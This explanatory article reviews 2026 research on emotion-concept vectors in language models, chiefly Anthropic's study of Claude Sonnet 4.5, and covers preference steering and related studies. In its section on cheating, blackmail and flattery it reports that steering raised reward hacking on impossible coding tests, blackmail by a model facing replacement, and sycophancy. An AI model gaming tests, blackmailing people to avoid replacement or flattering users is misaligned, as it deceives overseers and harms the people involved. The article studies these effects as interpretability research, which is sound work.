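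After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Practice was essential, because advice that is correct in a paused game can be useless to a player with half a second to apply it. When the teacher wrote advice only from Jev's failures, without testing it, the average after one round was 13.08, no better than before. Practice by the teacher alone or by Jev alone also did little, but practice by both raised the one-round average to 19.35.

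## Emotion representations and preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models may also acquire quick valuation that nobody planned, whereas Jev needed a teacher. Ilya Sutskever wondered whether they pick up something like emotion from human writing. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published evidence that they do, at least in part. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and affect the model's choices and behavior.

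Such patterns are useful to a model that predicts human writing, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't tell it how to behave in every situation. In situations they haven't covered, it may draw on what it has learned about people.

### From stories to vectors

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. The researchers calculated vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile", "desperate" and "calm", in four steps:

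1. Claude wrote about 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
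4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main ways in which its activations varied, and removed these from every vector.

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers. If they average (5, 2, 3) for stories about desperation and (2, 2, 1) for all the stories, the difference is (3, 0, 2). If the third number varies most in neutral dialogues, it probably reflects something other than emotion, so Step 4 sets it to zero, and the "desperate" vector is (3, 0, 0).

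The researchers measure how active a vector is on new text by calculating how far the model's activations point in its direction. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it as the model runs. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is one-twentieth the size of typical activations.

The vectors passed several checks. They were most active on passages in other documents that expressed the matching emotion. As the dose of Tylenol a user mentioned taking rose to dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's pleasantness ratings for 45 of the emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, since a much simpler analysis of the words might reveal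 the same pattern. The checks show that the model represents emotion concepts, but they do not show that it uses those representations when making choices.

### Choosing between 64 activities

To test that, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which of two, labelled A and B, it would prefer. They began its answer with an opening bracket and compared the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They tested every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. From the results they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players.

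Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors on the words describing the activity. The table gives some examples.

| Activity | Rating | "Blissful" activity | "Hostile" activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit being uncertain or possibly wrong | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important to someone | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Brainstorm wild and creative ideas | 2023 | 0.038 | −0.013 |
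| Format data into tables | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Be rushed to respond before feeling ready | 1139 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Help defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |

Over all 64 activities, the rating correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with "hostile". These correlations are partly due to 16 unsafe or misaligned activities, such as planning a terrorist attack, most of which had very low ratings. Among the other 48, the correlations were about 0.49 and −0.51. So the vectors also help predict choices between harmless activities, but with large exceptions, such as the boring work in the table.

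To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices or only correlate with them, the researchers steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity's win rate against one that started with the same rating would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

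They repeated this with 35 vectors in total. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preference, the more it shifted the ratings when added (r = 0.85). This is the most convincing part of the experiment because all the vectors had the same strength. If steering had only confused the model, the shifts should not have matched the earlier correlations so closely.

The model is probably still somewhat confused at this strength. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, adding "blissful" at 0.3 led it to call the fraud "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

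Claude chose A or B without writing any reasoning first, so the experiment may have measured heuristic valuation similar to the affect heuristic. The pleasantness of an emotion largely predicted how its vector related to preference (r = 0.76), which fits this interpretation. However, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the results only as self-reported preferences. A large network may also look ahead to some extent within a single pass, as one of Leela's chess networks appears to do. And Claude never had to carry out the activity it picked, so its choices had no consequences.

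*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of internal valuation by starting from choices instead of emotion stories. The researchers had an open-weight model, Gemma-3-27B, choose which of two tasks to complete, calculated how much it favoured each task, and found a direction in its activations that predicted these values. They then added this preference vector to one task's description and subtracted it from the other's, at a strength of only 0.06. The model chose a given task about 99% of the time when they added the vector to its description and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

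The preference vector also tracked changes in the model's preferences. Harmful tasks normally scored lower on it than harmless ones, but scored higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A comparison program that encoded only the text of the same conversations did not show this reversal, so the vector probably measures more than how harmful a task sounds.

### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

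Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect behavior, using seven programming tasks in which no honest solution could pass all the tests. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than ordinary code can. The numbers in the test lists increased in equal steps, so a program could pass by checking a few of them and applying a formula, but it would give wrong sums for other lists. Passing this way is reward hacking, which means meeting the measured target while defeating its purpose.

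In a second test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The test measured how often the model tried to blackmail him.

| Test and strength | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Calm" subtracted | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
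| Adding up a list, 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven programming tasks, 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 65% | about 5% | about 10% |

The paper describes the change from 5% to 70% as a fourteen-fold increase. That figure compares the two extremes of steering, so it overstates how much adding "desperate" changes the model's normal behaviour.

Other emotion vectors served as controls in the blackmail test. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Adding a little "angry" also increased it, but when a lot was added, the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer threaten to reveal it. The blackmail results come from an earlier, unreleased version of the model, because the released version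 recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it harsher, so adding calm did not always improve its conduct. When one user believed that his paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested that he was noticing coincidences. With "loving" added, it encouraged him to see his painting as a gift. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at him and told him to see a psychiatrist at once.

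Steering did not always show in the writing. When the "calm" vector was subtracted, the model wrote in capitals and included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding the "desperate" vector led it to cheat on the same task, but its written reasoning looked composed and did not reveal the cause.

### Deadlines and failed attempts

The "desperate" vector responded to pressure. In the list task, it started low, rose after each failed attempt, and fell when the dishonest solution passed. In a long programming session, it rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In the blackmail test, it rose sharply as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain", according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers.

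These individual transcripts do not show how strongly a deadline normally affects the vector, partly because the researchers found many of their examples by looking for transcripts where a vector was most active. A better test would change only the number of minutes or tokens left, as the researchers did with the dose of Tylenol.

Subtracting "desperate" reduced cheating in the list task from 30% to zero, which suggests that its normal activity contributes to the cheating. In Marinier and colleagues' maze program, by contrast, a build-up of bad feeling led the agent to give up. Giving up would have been right in the impossible programming tasks, but desperation made Claude more likely to find a dishonest way to continue.

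### A concept in use or a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state in Claude's activity like the one that keeps a person sad after terrible news, even while they read something cheerful. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes about a frightened child, they track the child's fear, and they may return to Claude's own role when the story ends. The same vectors apply to the user, fictional characters and the assistant.

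The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. Choosing among fifteen emotions, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of test dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the test dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. For example, the model might store the emotion alongside earlier tokens and look it up when needed.

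*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that such storage can affect choices. As a model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Berg and Kaiser had models describe visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then had each model process the same text again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the passages about one zone. After they stopped adding the vector, they asked the model which zone it would continue in.

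Five of the seven open-weight models clearly favoured zones with a pleasant vector and avoided zones with an unpleasant one, and the effect grew with the strength of the steering. The visible words were the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from the saved results. Random vectors and vectors for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor had much smaller effects. In the one family of models that Berg and Kaiser followed through training, the effect was small until developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers.

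This resembles a somatic marker, except that the models seem to have stored the value as a fact about the zone. The effect was just as large when the steered passages described visits by someone called Maya. The steering also changed the models' predictions about what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose.

None of these findings shows that a model feels anything, and both research groups say so. Asking the model does not help much. In tests described in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a pain vector to models and asked about their state while it was active. 94% of the time, a Llama model answered that nothing had changed, and the larger of two Qwen models gave that answer every time.

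### Results in other models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the first part of Anthropic's study with two small open-weight models, using nine stories per emotion. The main difference among the vectors again matched human ratings of pleasantness, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at each model's best layer. The match with how intense or calm an emotion is was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. They did not test whether the vectors affect behaviour.

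*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested this in nine small models. An independent emotion classifier detected the intended change in the text in 37 of 40 comparisons. But the small models separated opposite emotions less cleanly than Claude did. In Claude, the vectors for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions, while in the small models the vectors for "happy" and "sad" always pointed partly the same way.

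Steering has also changed the behavior of models other than Claude. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a Llama model along the dimension from unpleasant to pleasant reduced sycophancy from 78% to 47%, while the best single emotion vector reduced it by only 11 points. These studies make it likely that many language models contain emotion vectors, but Anthropic's results on blackmail and reward hacking still come mainly from one model.

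### Are these emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Anthropic found concepts of emotions, not states that function as emotions do in people. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. But Claude performs the same sequence of computations for each token whether or not its "afraid" vector is active. They also point out that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a single consistent "afraid" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion.

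The second argument is weaker than the first. Anthropic's researchers averaged over about 1,200 stories, which would produce one consistent vector even if the activity varied widely from story to story. The first argument identifies a real gap in the evidence, but Goldenberg and Gross did no experiments. A model's computation per token is fixed, but it can write more or fewer tokens before it acts, so researchers could test whether adding the "afraid" vector makes the model decide sooner or consider fewer options.

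Others question whose emotion the vectors represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, and that human writing already contains detailed relations among emotion concepts. Evidence that the model has emotions of its own would have to track the model's history in ways those inherited concepts can't fully explain. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the concepts probably come from human writing, but reply that they still matter. Claude works by playing the assistant as a character, so the representations it uses for characters also affect what the assistant does.

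### Do the vectors help the model choose well?

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) suggests that emotion could help an agent with a limited search budget decide what deserves attention and when to change course. It calls an emotion vector functional if adding it changes behaviour, so a vector that made every choice worse would still qualify.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, comes closer to testing whether emotion vectors improve choices. He gave a very small model (one billion parameters) a choice between a blue path that had harmed earlier travellers and a safe red one. The model had a strong bias toward blue, so it had to use information about the paths to choose safely. Some prompts described what had happened before, and in some Glover also added an emotion vector recorded from the earlier experiences.

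| What the model received | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Emotion vector only | 22% |
| Description only | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

Glover's comparison of the model that had only the description to Damasio's patients is appealing, but each figure comes from only 40 answers. Glover also chose the vector's strength after finding that weaker vectors had no effect. At that strength, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. The figures exclude invalid answers, which could distort the comparison, as excluding slow players did in the public goods game. A control group with the description and an unrelated vector of the same size would show whether the emotion itself mattered.

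To test whether emotion vectors help Claude make quick choices, researchers would need choices where one option is known to be better, and they would need to remove the vectors as well as add them. Suppose the model picks the better option 80% of the time when it must answer at once and 90% of the time when it can reason first. Researchers could remove the emotion vectors from its activations and, in a separate run, remove the same number of random directions. If only removing the emotion vectors lowered the scores, say to 65% and 88%, the vectors would be helping with quick valuation, and deliberation could largely replace them. If only the tone of the answers changed, the vectors would be affecting the model's writing but not its choices. If removing the vectors raised the scores, they would have been making its choices worse.

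Subtracting the "desperate" representation reduced cheating in the programming tests, which suggests that it hinders the model. But those tasks had no honest solution, so trying harder could not have helped. On a difficult task that can be solved honestly, a signal that grows with each failure might lead the model to drop a method that isn't working and look for another. Repeating the steering on such tasks would show whether it does.
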